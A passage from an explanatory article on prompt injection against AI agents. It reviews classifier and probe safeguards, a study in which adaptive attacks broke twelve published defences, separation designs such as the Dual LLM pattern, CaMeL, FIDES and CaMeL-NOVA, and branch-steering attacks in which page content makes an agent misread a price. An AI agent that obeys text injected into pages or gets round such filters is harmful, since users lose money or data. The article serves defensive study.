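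People may be worse than the classifier at catching dangerous commands. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports that in a later Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, while the classifier caught 89%. But the classifier can also block defensive actions. In an attack that security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in August, the classifier allowed a malicious program to start, then blocked Claude's command to stop it (Willison, 2026).

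Withholding tool results from the classifier makes sense for typed commands, whose effects are usually clear from their text. It is harder with a click, because the classifier also needs to know what is under the pointer. That information comes from the page, which an attacker may control.

### What the safeguards add

Anthropic's tests show a large benefit in the browser and a smaller one in computer use. The table gives results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, with safeguards and extended thinking on. The browser test had full auto mode, while the computer-use test had only the probes.

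| Model | Computer use, attempts that succeeded | Computer use, scenarios broken | Browser use, attempts that succeeded | Browser use, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

For Opus 5 in the browser, auto mode reduced the share of successful attempts from 3.70% to zero and the number of scenarios with at least one success from 11 to zero.

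Results from the less resistant models are better evidence for auto mode because it had more attacks to stop. Without safeguards, about 400 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and about 380 against Mythos 5. With auto mode on, one succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none against Mythos 5.

Zero failures in 129 scenarios do not show that the true failure rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what agents encounter, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no failures about one time in 20. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the testers revised their attacks after auto mode blocked them.

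In computer use, the probes reduced the share of successful attempts by 28% (Opus 4.8) to 54% (Opus 5), but they hardly changed the number of scenarios that attackers could break. Opus 5 failed in one scenario with or without them. In that scenario, successes fell from about 15 in 200 attempts to about 7 (3.5%). An attacker with a single attempt would have about half the chance of success. But if attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 would still have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.965²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

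The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern. Anthropic reported that safeguards reduced the success rate of a single attempt from 17.8% to 9.7%. The share of attacker goals achieved at least once in 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%, which matches a drop from 11 to 8 goals out of 14.

Safeguards also have to avoid interrupting ordinary work. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced browser safeguards that produced a fifteenth as many false alarms in real use as the previous ones. In a test of 389 scenarios with standard thinking, attacks succeeded in three scenarios (0.77%) with the new safeguards and one (0.26%) with the old. That is probably a good tradeoff, since people tend to switch off safeguards that keep interrupting them.

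### Twelve defences against determined attackers

Filters can look much stronger in their developers' tests than they are against an attacker who knows how they work. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

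For each defence, the researchers chose the automated method they thought most likely to work. Some methods used the model's gradients, some trained another model to write attacks by reinforcement learning, and some repeatedly revised earlier attacks to find better ones. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, rather than how efficiently. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The table shows the highest success rates they report for automated attacks.

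| Approach | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| Prompts | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Prompts | RPO | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI Detector | above 90% |
| Filters | PromptGuard | above 90% |
| Filters | Model Armor | above 90% |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
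| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | all cases tested |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 95% |

None of the twelve defences was robust. The rates can't be used to rank them, because the researchers used different tests for different defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce harmful material.

The hidden checks rely on information the attacker supposedly lacks. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent still requests the same action, MELON attributes the action to injected text. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

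The automated attacker had access to the filters' confidence scores, which many real attackers would lack. But the human participants, with only limited feedback, together succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated. The automated search succeeded in 69% of the subset of scenarios that both faced.

Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections did not look harmful or contain an obvious attempt to override the user. A filter strict enough to catch them would also flag many harmless messages. They still recommend filtering as one part of a defence, because filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

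The study used text and older models, so its rates don't predict how Opus 5 would do on screenshots. Anthropic cites the study in its warning about fixed sets of attacks.

### Whether two layers fail independently

Anthropic says the two layers of auto mode fail independently, because the probes check incoming content and the classifier checks outgoing actions. If that were strictly true, multiplying their miss rates would give the share of attacks that get past both. Two layers that each missed 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. In general, the calculation is:

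*P(both miss) = P(probe misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the probe missed)*

If the classifier missed half of the attacks that got past the probe, the combined rate would be 5%.

The layers have different information, which should help. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several filters did not solve the problem, but auto mode's classifier doesn't read the hostile text. This is a better design than adding a second detector that looks for the same signs as the first.

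Some attacks may still be hard for both layers to catch. If a hostile message asks for something close to the user's task, the probe has more trouble distinguishing it from normal page content, and the classifier has more trouble distinguishing the resulting action from something the user wanted. In VPI-Bench, agents were much more likely to try to carry out attacks contained in emails when the user had asked them to send replies. An attacker who can see which attempts fail will also tend to find the attacks that both layers miss.

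Anthropic's browser results don't show how far the failures of the probes and the classifier overlap, because they give only the combined rate. Separate miss rates for the two on the same attacks would show this.

### Why pictures have no equivalent of encoding

Encoding works on web pages because the browser follows a fixed grammar, so its developers can specify exactly which characters start a tag in each part of a page. The site's software can also identify which text came from a guest, because it inserts that text into the page. And encoding changes how the browser processes a review without changing what people read.

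A screenshot offers none of these advantages. A vision-language model responds to what a picture means, so no particular pixels turn it into a command. The same request can appear as a sentence, a button or an arrow, in any colour or typeface. The agent's software has no record of which parts of the picture came from a stranger. It could blur or cover all the text, but then the agent couldn't read the price or fill in the booking form. If the agent can still understand the review, it can also understand a hostile request in it.

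Some defences for text, such as encoding, treat all untrusted text alike. One version of spotlighting encodes whole passages, but the model has to decode them to use them, which makes any hostile request readable again. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues converted text into an image, but this also leaves the request readable, and some models still follow it.

Content Security Policy (CSP) is easier to adapt to agents, because it limits which scripts may run without interpreting them. The equivalent for an agent would be a limit on its actions, which the developer or user would have to set before the agent saw the page.

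## Fixing the commands before the data is read

Programs that use databases also mixed commands with data, and programmers fixed this completely by sending the database its command first and the user's text afterwards. Several research groups now build AI agents in a similar way. One model writes the agent's steps before any outside content arrives, and another reads that content but cannot change the steps. This provides a guarantee about which steps an agent can take, even on a screen, but agents that work on screens this way complete far fewer tasks.

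### A command made from pasted text

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a university's website has a search box for surnames, and a visitor types Smith. The website's program might send this command:

`SELECT * FROM students WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

One example is a database command that retrieves the full record of every student whose surname is Smith. In a similar example from eWeek's *Inoculating Yourself Against SQL Injection*, the program builds its command by joining the programmer's text to whatever the visitor typed. The database receives a single string, with nothing to mark which characters the programmer wrote and which the visitor typed.

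The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. If a visitor searches for O'Brien, the database reads the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark. It treats O as the surname and Brien as the next part of the command, which isn't valid, so it returns an error. The visitor has changed the structure of the command by accident. In SQL injection, an attacker does this deliberately by typing text that the database accepts as a valid command.

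A prepared statement, also called a parameterised query, prevents this. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where the name should go:

`SELECT * FROM students WHERE surname = ?`

The database first parses the command, working out which table to search, which column to compare and where a value is missing. The program sends the name only after that, and the database compares O'Brien, apostrophe included, with the surname in each record. Because the parsing is over, nothing in the name can become a command.

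The fix has two limits. First, a placeholder can stand for a value but not for part of the command's structure, such as the column that sorts the results, because the structure must be in place before the database can parse the command. In February 2026 GCVE, a public database of software flaws, listed an SQL injection flaw in the sorting clause of a command in FacturaScripts, an accounting program. Programmers can avoid such flaws by letting visitors choose from a fixed list of columns. Second, a prepared statement does not check whether a value is honest or appropriate, so a visitor who types somebody else's surname gets that person's record.

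### Why the fix spread slowly

The first public description of SQL injection appeared in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on 25 December 1998, in rain.forest.puppy's *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (1998), a collection of flaws in web servers. More than 25 years later, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second, up from third the year before.

At first, many programmers did not know about the problem or misunderstood it. *NT ODBC Remote Compromise*, an early advisory by Astley and Rain Forest Puppy, describes it as a failure to quote special characters correctly. That suggests the smaller repair of quoting each piece of text correctly. Quoting can work, but the programmer has to remember it every time and follow the rules of the particular database. In 2001, Litchfield's *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages* called the flaw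 "all too common" and blamed developers' ignorance of it. The eWeek columnist admits to writing such code too.

SQL injection persisted long after developers knew how to prevent it. In March 2024, CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, and the FBI complained that manufacturers were still shipping products with the flaw, although effective remedies had existed for most of the past two decades. Attackers had recently exploited it in a file-transfer product from Progress. The thefts affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to figures from the security company Emsisoft cited in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). An editor's note in SANS's *Secure by Design Alert* (2024) calls SQL injection the "least necessary" vulnerability and blames companies' preference for shipping products quickly.

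The old method also survives because a command made from pasted text returns the right records for Smith and so passes most ordinary tests. Programmers have to replace every such command separately, and an attacker may need only one that they miss.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more positive about the outcome, saying that attacks peaked around 2010 and that a decade of breaches led to better default settings and practices, so the flaw is now rare in websites. This can be true even though MITRE ranks the flaw second, because the ranking does not measure what share of websites have it. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), the ranking uses 39,080 vulnerability records published between June 2024 and June 2025, which cover all kinds of software.

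Prepared statements require very little work from programmers, yet they took decades to spread. The equivalent for AI agents requires much more, so developers should not expect a faster transition.

### The NCSC's objection

David C argued in a post on 8 December 2025 that the database fix does not work for language models, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate place for a value.

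Suppose a recruiter asks a model whether a candidate's CV meets the requirements for a job, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The recruiter's question and the hidden text affect the model's prediction in the same way. Detectors, special training and markers around the CV are all attempts to add a distinction between commands and data that the model itself lacks. This fits the results for StruQ, ASIDE and the other defences that work inside a model, which lowered attack success rates, but not to zero.

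David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks they cannot fully repair a language model, so they should assume that attackers will sometimes deceive it and should limit the consequences with ordinary software. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

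Critics accept nearly all of this. Their main reply is that if one model cannot keep commands and data apart, developers can use two and put the boundary between them. David C's post also recommends such designs and cites one, CaMeL, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two large language models (LLMs). The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside content. The quarantined model reads outside content but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes messages between them.

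If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works like this:

1. The privileged model requests the latest email and gives it the name $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2 to the user.

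The privileged model receives only the variable names, which do the same job as the question mark in a prepared statement. A hostile email can ruin the summary, but it can't make the privileged model delete the user's other emails. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

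Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary can also be dangerous, for example by persuading the user to paste private data into a hostile site. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) finds a similar weakness in an email assistant whose quarantined model drafts replies. An attacker could make the draft include private data or a new injection aimed at the user's colleagues.

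### CaMeL turns the request into a program

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich found another weakness in Willison's pattern and built a system called CaMeL to address it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains both.

Suppose the user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The planner, CaMeL's privileged model, receives only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that fetches the last email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address from it, and sends the reminder to that address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program.

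The email can't add a fourth step, but it can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. Under Willison's original pattern, the assistant would send the reminder there. CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call. It can send the reminder if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise ask the user.

Somebody has to write and maintain those policies. If they are too strict, the assistant will ask for approval so often that users agree without looking. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, finds security policies hard to think through and worries about leaving them to ordinary users. The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is "not fully solved".

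Writing the whole program first also lets software inspect it before anything happens. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts each plan into a map of all the paths it could take. A program called a model checker then tests a rule on every path, such as a ban on sending messages to untrusted recipients. If a path breaks the rule, the planner receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. The method can reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops by assuming they may repeat any number of times.

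### FIDES plans one step at a time

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system at Microsoft called FIDES. Its planner chooses one action, learns that the action is complete, and then chooses the next. Suppose the user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, add the meeting to a calendar. FIDES would proceed as follows:

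1. The planner requests the emails. FIDES stores any untrusted parts as variables and shows the planner only their names.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request. FIDES forces the answer to be either true or false.
3. The planner looks at the answer. If it is true, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
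4. The planner requests a calendar entry with that variable, and FIDES checks the request against a policy before carrying it out.

A true-or-false answer carries one bit of information, which is too little to hold an instruction. The emails can therefore influence whether the planner creates an entry but can't give the planner a new task, though they can still supply the wrong date.

Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks by whether the right actions depend on the data. If ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) is the set of action sequences that would complete task *t* when the data is *d*, the task is data independent if:

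*⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅*

The symbol ⋂ denotes the sequences common to these sets for every possible *d*, so the condition is that at least one sequence works whatever the data is. "Send my last three emails to Alice" meets this condition because the agent can forward the emails without knowing what they say. The meeting task fails it because the agent should create an entry only for some emails.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent with no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded. Against FIDES without the checks, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped its planner from opening a variable and reading the hostile text. With the checks on, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues examined them and concluded that none had succeeded.

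The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the percentage of tasks that are data dependent.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

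On average, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary agent under the same checks, but about 34 points lower than that of an ordinary agent without them. Part of the loss occurred because GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs about agents that fix their plans in advance. Dongol compares each agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and the same checks but never obeys outside content. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the imaginary agent would not also reveal. For example, if an assistant already sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker learns nothing new by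 using an injection to obtain the calendar, but would by using one to obtain a password reset code.

Dongol's proofs show that a fixed plan is not enough if the model that reads outside content can also request tools. By the time the agent first reads untrusted content, the surrounding software must then have withdrawn any tools an injection could use. If one model requests tools and a separate model reads outside content, an injection can only corrupt an answer. The proofs concern leaks, so they don't rule out other harm, such as a deleted file.

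### A plan for a screen the planner never sees

CaMeL and FIDES rely on tools with clear names and purposes. A screen-reading agent mostly has clicks and keystrokes, and it needs to know what is on the screen to use them. In January 2026 Foerster and colleagues presented CaMeL-NOVA, which applies CaMeL's design to screens. They observed that a screen can show almost anything, but only a few possibilities usually matter at a given step. For example, the browser is open or closed, and a cookie banner covers the page or doesn't. A planner can prepare for each possibility without seeing the screen.

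The planner receives the user's request and writes a complete program, with all its branches, before the agent takes a screenshot. It has no button locations yet, so it writes a description such as "the Book button". When the interpreter reaches that line, it sends the description and a current screenshot to the perception model, then clicks at the coordinates the model returns. The perception model's answers go into the program's variables and never reach the planner.

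In each part of the plan, the program first gets a description of the screen from the perception model. A language model then compares the description with a condition the planner wrote earlier, such as "a login page is open", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The interpreter uses the result to choose a branch, and only then clicks or types. The program can also get text from the page's code, which sometimes helps it find small buttons.

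Foerster and colleagues gave the planner's system prompt common routines, such as closing cookie banners and recovering from a failed click. They also added two checks for reliability. Their perception models are complete screen-reading agents that sometimes skip ahead in a task, so another model checks that the perception model's reasoning matches the planner's description. The software also compares the screen before and after each action to see whether anything changed.

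With a small perception model called UI-TARS and three attempts per task, CaMeL-NOVA completed 35 of 60 tasks, while a version without these additions completed 11.

### Booking the hotel

For the hotel in Lisbon, part of the plan might look like this, in simplified form:

```
page = describe_screen("room type, dates, price per night")
if check(page, "The price is €150 or less") == OK:
    click(find("Book button for this room"))
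    click(find("arrival date field"))
    type_text(arrival_date)
    form = describe_screen("any error messages")
    if check(form, "A phone number is missing") == OK:
        click(find("phone number field"))
        type_text(user_phone)
else:
    stop("Could not confirm a room within the limit")
```

The planner writes this from the user's request, which in this example also includes the arrival date and a phone number. The interpreter then takes a screenshot, and the perception model reports a double room at €140 a night. The check returns OK, so the interpreter clicks the Book button and continues with the form.

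The perception model also processes the guest review, including the sentence addressed to AI assistants. If that sentence completely misleads the model, it can return a false description or the wrong coordinates. But no line of the plan opens the user's email, and the review cannot add one because the planner has already finished.

The review could still make the perception model misread the price, which would send the interpreter down the booking branch. Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering. Their design does not prevent it, just as a prepared statement doesn't prevent a visitor from typing someone else's surname.

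The plan can also use reviews. If the user wants a quiet room, the planner can add a check for complaints about noise and a branch that moves on to the next hotel if it finds any. The reviews then affect the choice of hotel through the result of that check.

The booking form is harder to plan for. This plan has a branch for a missing phone number because the planner predicted that the site might require one. If the site also requires a passport number and the plan has no branch for that, the agent cannot continue. An ordinary agent would see the error message and look for the number or ask the user.

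The design also helps protect privacy. The planner needs to be a powerful model, which usually means sending data to an AI company, but it receives only the request. A smaller perception model can run on the user's computer, so the contents of the screen can stay there.

### Longer plans and higher costs

Foerster and colleagues compared 886 CaMeL-NOVA plans for screen tasks with 242 CaMeL plans for AgentDojo, where agents use typed tools, which accept and return data in fixed formats. The table gives averages per plan.

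| | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL-NOVA on screens |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's answer | 1.9 | 24.2 |

About half of the steps in a screen plan are for situations that don't arise in a given run. Plans for the Chrome browser were among the longest, averaging 50.8 tool calls, compared with 19.2 for the word processor LibreOffice Writer. The 24 branches in the last row of the table matter most for security, because a false answer at any of them could make the program take the wrong path.

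CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent on a set of 17 tasks. This ratio understates the difference in price because output tokens, which cost more than input tokens, rose from about 13,000 to 456,000. Most of that increase came from the long programs the planner writes. The planner and the other paid models cost $5.40 in total for the 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each. The undefended agent ran on the researchers' own hardware, so they counted its cost as zero.

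They also adapted FIDES to screens. Its planner has to react to the screen after every step, so they let it see the results of checks. In principle, a planner with unlimited queries could reconstruct a page's text from the answers, so they limited it to 15 screen actions, 70 function calls in total and five uses of any one answer. This version succeeded about as often as CaMeL-NOVA with five attempts, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and cost $76.07, because it sends the whole history to the planner at every step.

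### What the 57% figure measures

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA retains "up to 57%" of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld. That figure is for five attempts at each task, where a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. With one attempt, the figure is 28.4%.

The choice of tasks also matters. OSWorld has 369 tasks, 339 of which have a usable automatic test of success. Foerster and colleagues ran each undefended model once, with a limit of 15 steps, then tested CaMeL-NOVA on the tasks that model had solved, using the same model for perception.

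| Perception model | Tasks it solved undefended | CaMeL-NOVA, one attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 1.5 (7B) | 60 | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA (32B) | 76 | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 56.9% |

The undefended models score 100% on these sets by construction, so the percentages show how much ability the defence preserves, not how many OSWorld tasks it can solve. The selection slightly disadvantages CaMeL-NOVA, because an undefended model may have solved some tasks by luck and would fail them on a second try. But it also favours short tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.7% on OSWorld under the 15-step limit and has a published score of 58.1% with 50, so the test leaves out many tasks that Claude can solve with more steps.

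Five attempts are less useful in practice than in a benchmark. OSWorld's test programs show which attempt succeeded, but a user would need some other way to tell. An agent that tries five times to book a room could also make several bookings. And more attempts help little with some tasks, which the planner evidently fails nearly every time. If each attempt had an independent 28.4% chance of success, five would solve 81% of the tasks (1 − 0.716⁵), but the actual figure is 57%.

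The paper's other headline figure is an improvement of up to 19% for small open models. On all of OSWorld, UI-TARS scored 29.0% with CaMeL-NOVA and 24.4% alone, but it had three attempts with CaMeL-NOVA and only one without. With one attempt each, UI-TARS solved 51 of the 339 automatically tested tasks with CaMeL-NOVA and 60 alone. It is still impressive that the results were so close when the planner never sees the screen, although the planner was also a much larger model than UI-TARS.

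Success depends mostly on the planner. On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, replacing the perception model with OpenCUA or Claude raised the best-of-five score by no more than about 3 points. Among nine planners tested on a set of 17 tasks, GPT-5 had the highest best-of-five result, with 12 tasks solved, and DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 had the lowest, with 4 each.

Developers have released much stronger models since Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so a current undefended agent would probably have a larger lead on the full benchmark than these figures suggest. Better planners should help CaMeL-NOVA too, but nobody has shown that they would close the gap.

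### Tasks that nobody can plan unseen

Some tasks are hard to plan because the request is vague. One OSWorld task starts on drugs.com and asks the agent to browse "the natural products database". The right page is a few clicks away, in a list of drugs by category. The planner can't see this, and Foerster and colleagues found that planners too readily left the site to search for other natural products databases from their training data. They reduced these mistakes by prompting the planner to explore the open site first. A user could also help by describing what is on the screen.

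Better planning can't solve a task in which the data specifies the steps. If the user asks an agent to set up a printer by following an online manual, the manual could require almost any sequence of clicks. Branches help only when the planner can list the possibilities. A program with *n* yes-or-no checks can distinguish at most 2ⁿ cases, and the planner has to write the steps for each one before seeing the manual.

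Costa and colleagues ran into this problem in the banking tasks, many of which require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocked most of these tasks, as its policy required. In another of their examples, a user asks an agent to complete everything due today on a to-do list, and the agent has to read the list to know which tools it needs.

As a partial solution, the planner can let the quarantined model choose from a menu of a few actions that the user would accept, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding an email or sending an out-of-office reply. The email's content can then affect which action the model chooses but can't add one to the menu, much as a website visitor can choose a sorting column only from a fixed list. This works for an office assistant with a few routine jobs. A menu that covered the instructions in every printer manual would have to include nearly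 everything the agent can do, so it would offer little protection.

The user could instead trust the manual and let the planner read it. That may be reasonable for a manual on the manufacturer's own site, but the guarantee would no longer protect the user from the manual's author.

The *Design Patterns* paper, as quoted in Conffab's post of the same title, concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to provide reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. It recommends building agents for narrower purposes. CaMeL-NOVA is a partial exception, since it can attempt almost any task on a computer and still guarantee that nothing on the screen adds a step. But for a task like the printer manual, the user wants the agent to add steps from the screen.

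## How data can still steer a protected program

Processors can now block anything that arrived as input from running, which separates code from data in memory about as firmly as prepared statements do in databases. Some attackers responded by reusing instructions that were already in the program, and others by changing a value the program used to make a decision. An agent with a fixed plan has a similar weakness. A web page can't add a step to the plan, but it can cause the model that reads the screen to report something false, and the agent acts on those reports as it follows the plan.

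### When input becomes code

A computer keeps a program's instructions and its data in the same memory, both as numbers. Suppose a program written in C sets aside room for a 20-character name and copies in whatever a visitor types. C doesn't check the length unless the programmer writes a check. If the visitor types 200 characters, the extra ones overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which is called a buffer overflow.

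The neighbouring memory often holds a return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current part of the program finishes. In the classic attack, the attacker's input contained machine instructions and changed the return address to point to them, so the processor ran them. In the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov describes such code as "usually masquerading as data".

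The remedy is to make each region of memory writable or executable, but never both. Input can go only into writable regions, and the processor won't run anything from those. The hardware feature behind this is the no-execute bit, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists alongside prepared statements as an example of separating instructions from data. Both work without anyone having to recognise hostile input.

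The rule also causes trouble for some legitimate software. Shmatikov cites ActionScript, the language of Adobe Flash, whose software wrote instructions while running and then executed them. Such programs need an exception, much as an agent does when the user asks it to follow a printer manual.

### Reusing the program's own code

Non-executable memory stops the processor from running an attacker's instructions, but the attacker can still use a buffer overflow to point the return address at code already in memory. In a return-into-libc attack, that code is a function in libc, the standard library that nearly every C program loads. Shacham's 2008 Black Hat slides, *Return-Oriented Programming*, trace the technique to the programmer Solar Designer in 1997.

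*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that reusing a program's existing code is as powerful as injecting new code. Earlier attacks that reused code seemed limited to calling whole functions in a row, and defenders could remove the most dangerous ones. Shacham's method, return-oriented programming, instead combines many short sequences of existing instructions and calls no functions. With enough of these sequences, an attacker can make the program compute anything. Some of the instructions are ones the programmer never intended, because x86 processors read the same bytes differently depending on where they start.

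A later and fuller paper, *Return-Oriented Programming*, shows that the method also works on SPARC, a processor design very different from x86. In all these attacks, the processor ran only instructions from executable memory, so the separation between code and data held. But the attacker's data determined which instructions ran and in what order.

### Control-flow integrity and its gap

In *Control-Flow Integrity*, Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) proposed a defence that also stops this reuse of code. Before a program runs, a tool works out which jumps its design allows. For example, a function should return only to a place that could have called it. The tool then adds a check before each jump whose destination the program calculates while running, and the program stops if the destination isn't allowed. A companion paper, *A Theory of Secure Control-Flow*, defines control-flow integrity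 as execution that follows only the paths allowed by a policy fixed in advance. The guarantee holds even if an attacker can change any of the program's data.

*How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software* (2025) recommends combining these checks with protecting the stack, the region of memory that holds return addresses, so that an overflow can't reach them. The widely used LLVM compiler already offers this protection with little loss of speed.

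But the allowed paths include both sides of every decision. Suppose a server records in a variable whether a visitor has logged in, and opens the account page only if the value is "yes". An overflow that changes "no" to "yes" makes the server follow a path its programmers wrote, so every check passes.

Chen, Xu and colleagues, in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (2005), showed that this was a practical problem, at a time when most experts believed such attacks were rare against real software. They attacked several file-transfer, remote-login and web servers by changing values such as a user's identity, a configuration setting or the result of a decision, and compromised each server as seriously as they could have by hijacking its control flow. They also predicted that attackers would turn to these methods once better defences blocked the older ones. Twenty years later, Chong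 (2025), in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, found that still nobody had adequately addressed the threat. An earlier survey, *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks*, had reached the same conclusion.

One response is to check the flow of data as well. *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* describes a tool that works out which instructions should be able to write each value, then checks while the program runs that no other instruction has written it. The tool would then detect an overflow from the name field that changed the login variable.

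This works because a visitor's name should never change the login variable. An agent is harder to protect because the hotel's page is supposed to determine the price. If the perception model reports a false price, the value still arrives by the permitted path, so software can't detect the error by checking the path.

### Branch steering

Branch steering, which CaMeL-NOVA doesn't prevent, exploits such false reports. If something on the hotel's page makes the perception model return €140 for a €240 room, the plan takes its booking branch, and the user pays €180 too much for the two nights. The misleading content doesn't have to contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions could easily miss it.

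Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan. This is a strong assumption for a task such as booking one particular room, but it is more realistic for routines that appear in almost every plan, such as closing a cookie notice. CaMeL-NOVA's standard instructions for these routines also make its plans easier to predict.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues built STEER-Bench, a benchmark of 101 tasks ranging from making bank transfers to adjusting medicine doses. They could run 74 of its attack configurations on both CaMeL-NOVA and an ordinary agent that chooses each step after looking at the screen. The attacks succeeded in 65 of the 74 configurations against CaMeL-NOVA (87.8%) and 67 against the ordinary agent (90.5%).

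The fixed plan therefore gave almost no protection on this benchmark, which concentrates on harm that an attacker can cause without adding a step. The result is weak evidence of how CaMeL-NOVA would do against a more typical mix of attacks. CaMeL-NOVA also lacks the security policies of the original CaMeL, which Foerster and colleagues left out because policies for clicks are so hard to write.

### Checking the perception model's answers

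Foerster and colleagues tested two ways of catching false reports. In the first, another model compares the perception model's answer with the DOM, the browser's record of the page. The second adds a model from a different company, which looks at the screenshot and judges whether the answer makes sense. If a check flags a possible attack, the agent stops.

The idea comes from fault-tolerant computing, where engineers run independently written versions of a program and compare the results. It has some support in AI too, since an image designed to fool one model often doesn't fool another.

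Attacks defeated both checks. The table gives the results for attacks that imitated a cookie notice, and for harmless tasks with up to five attempts each.

| | Comparison with the DOM | With a second company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmless tasks with a false alarm | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |

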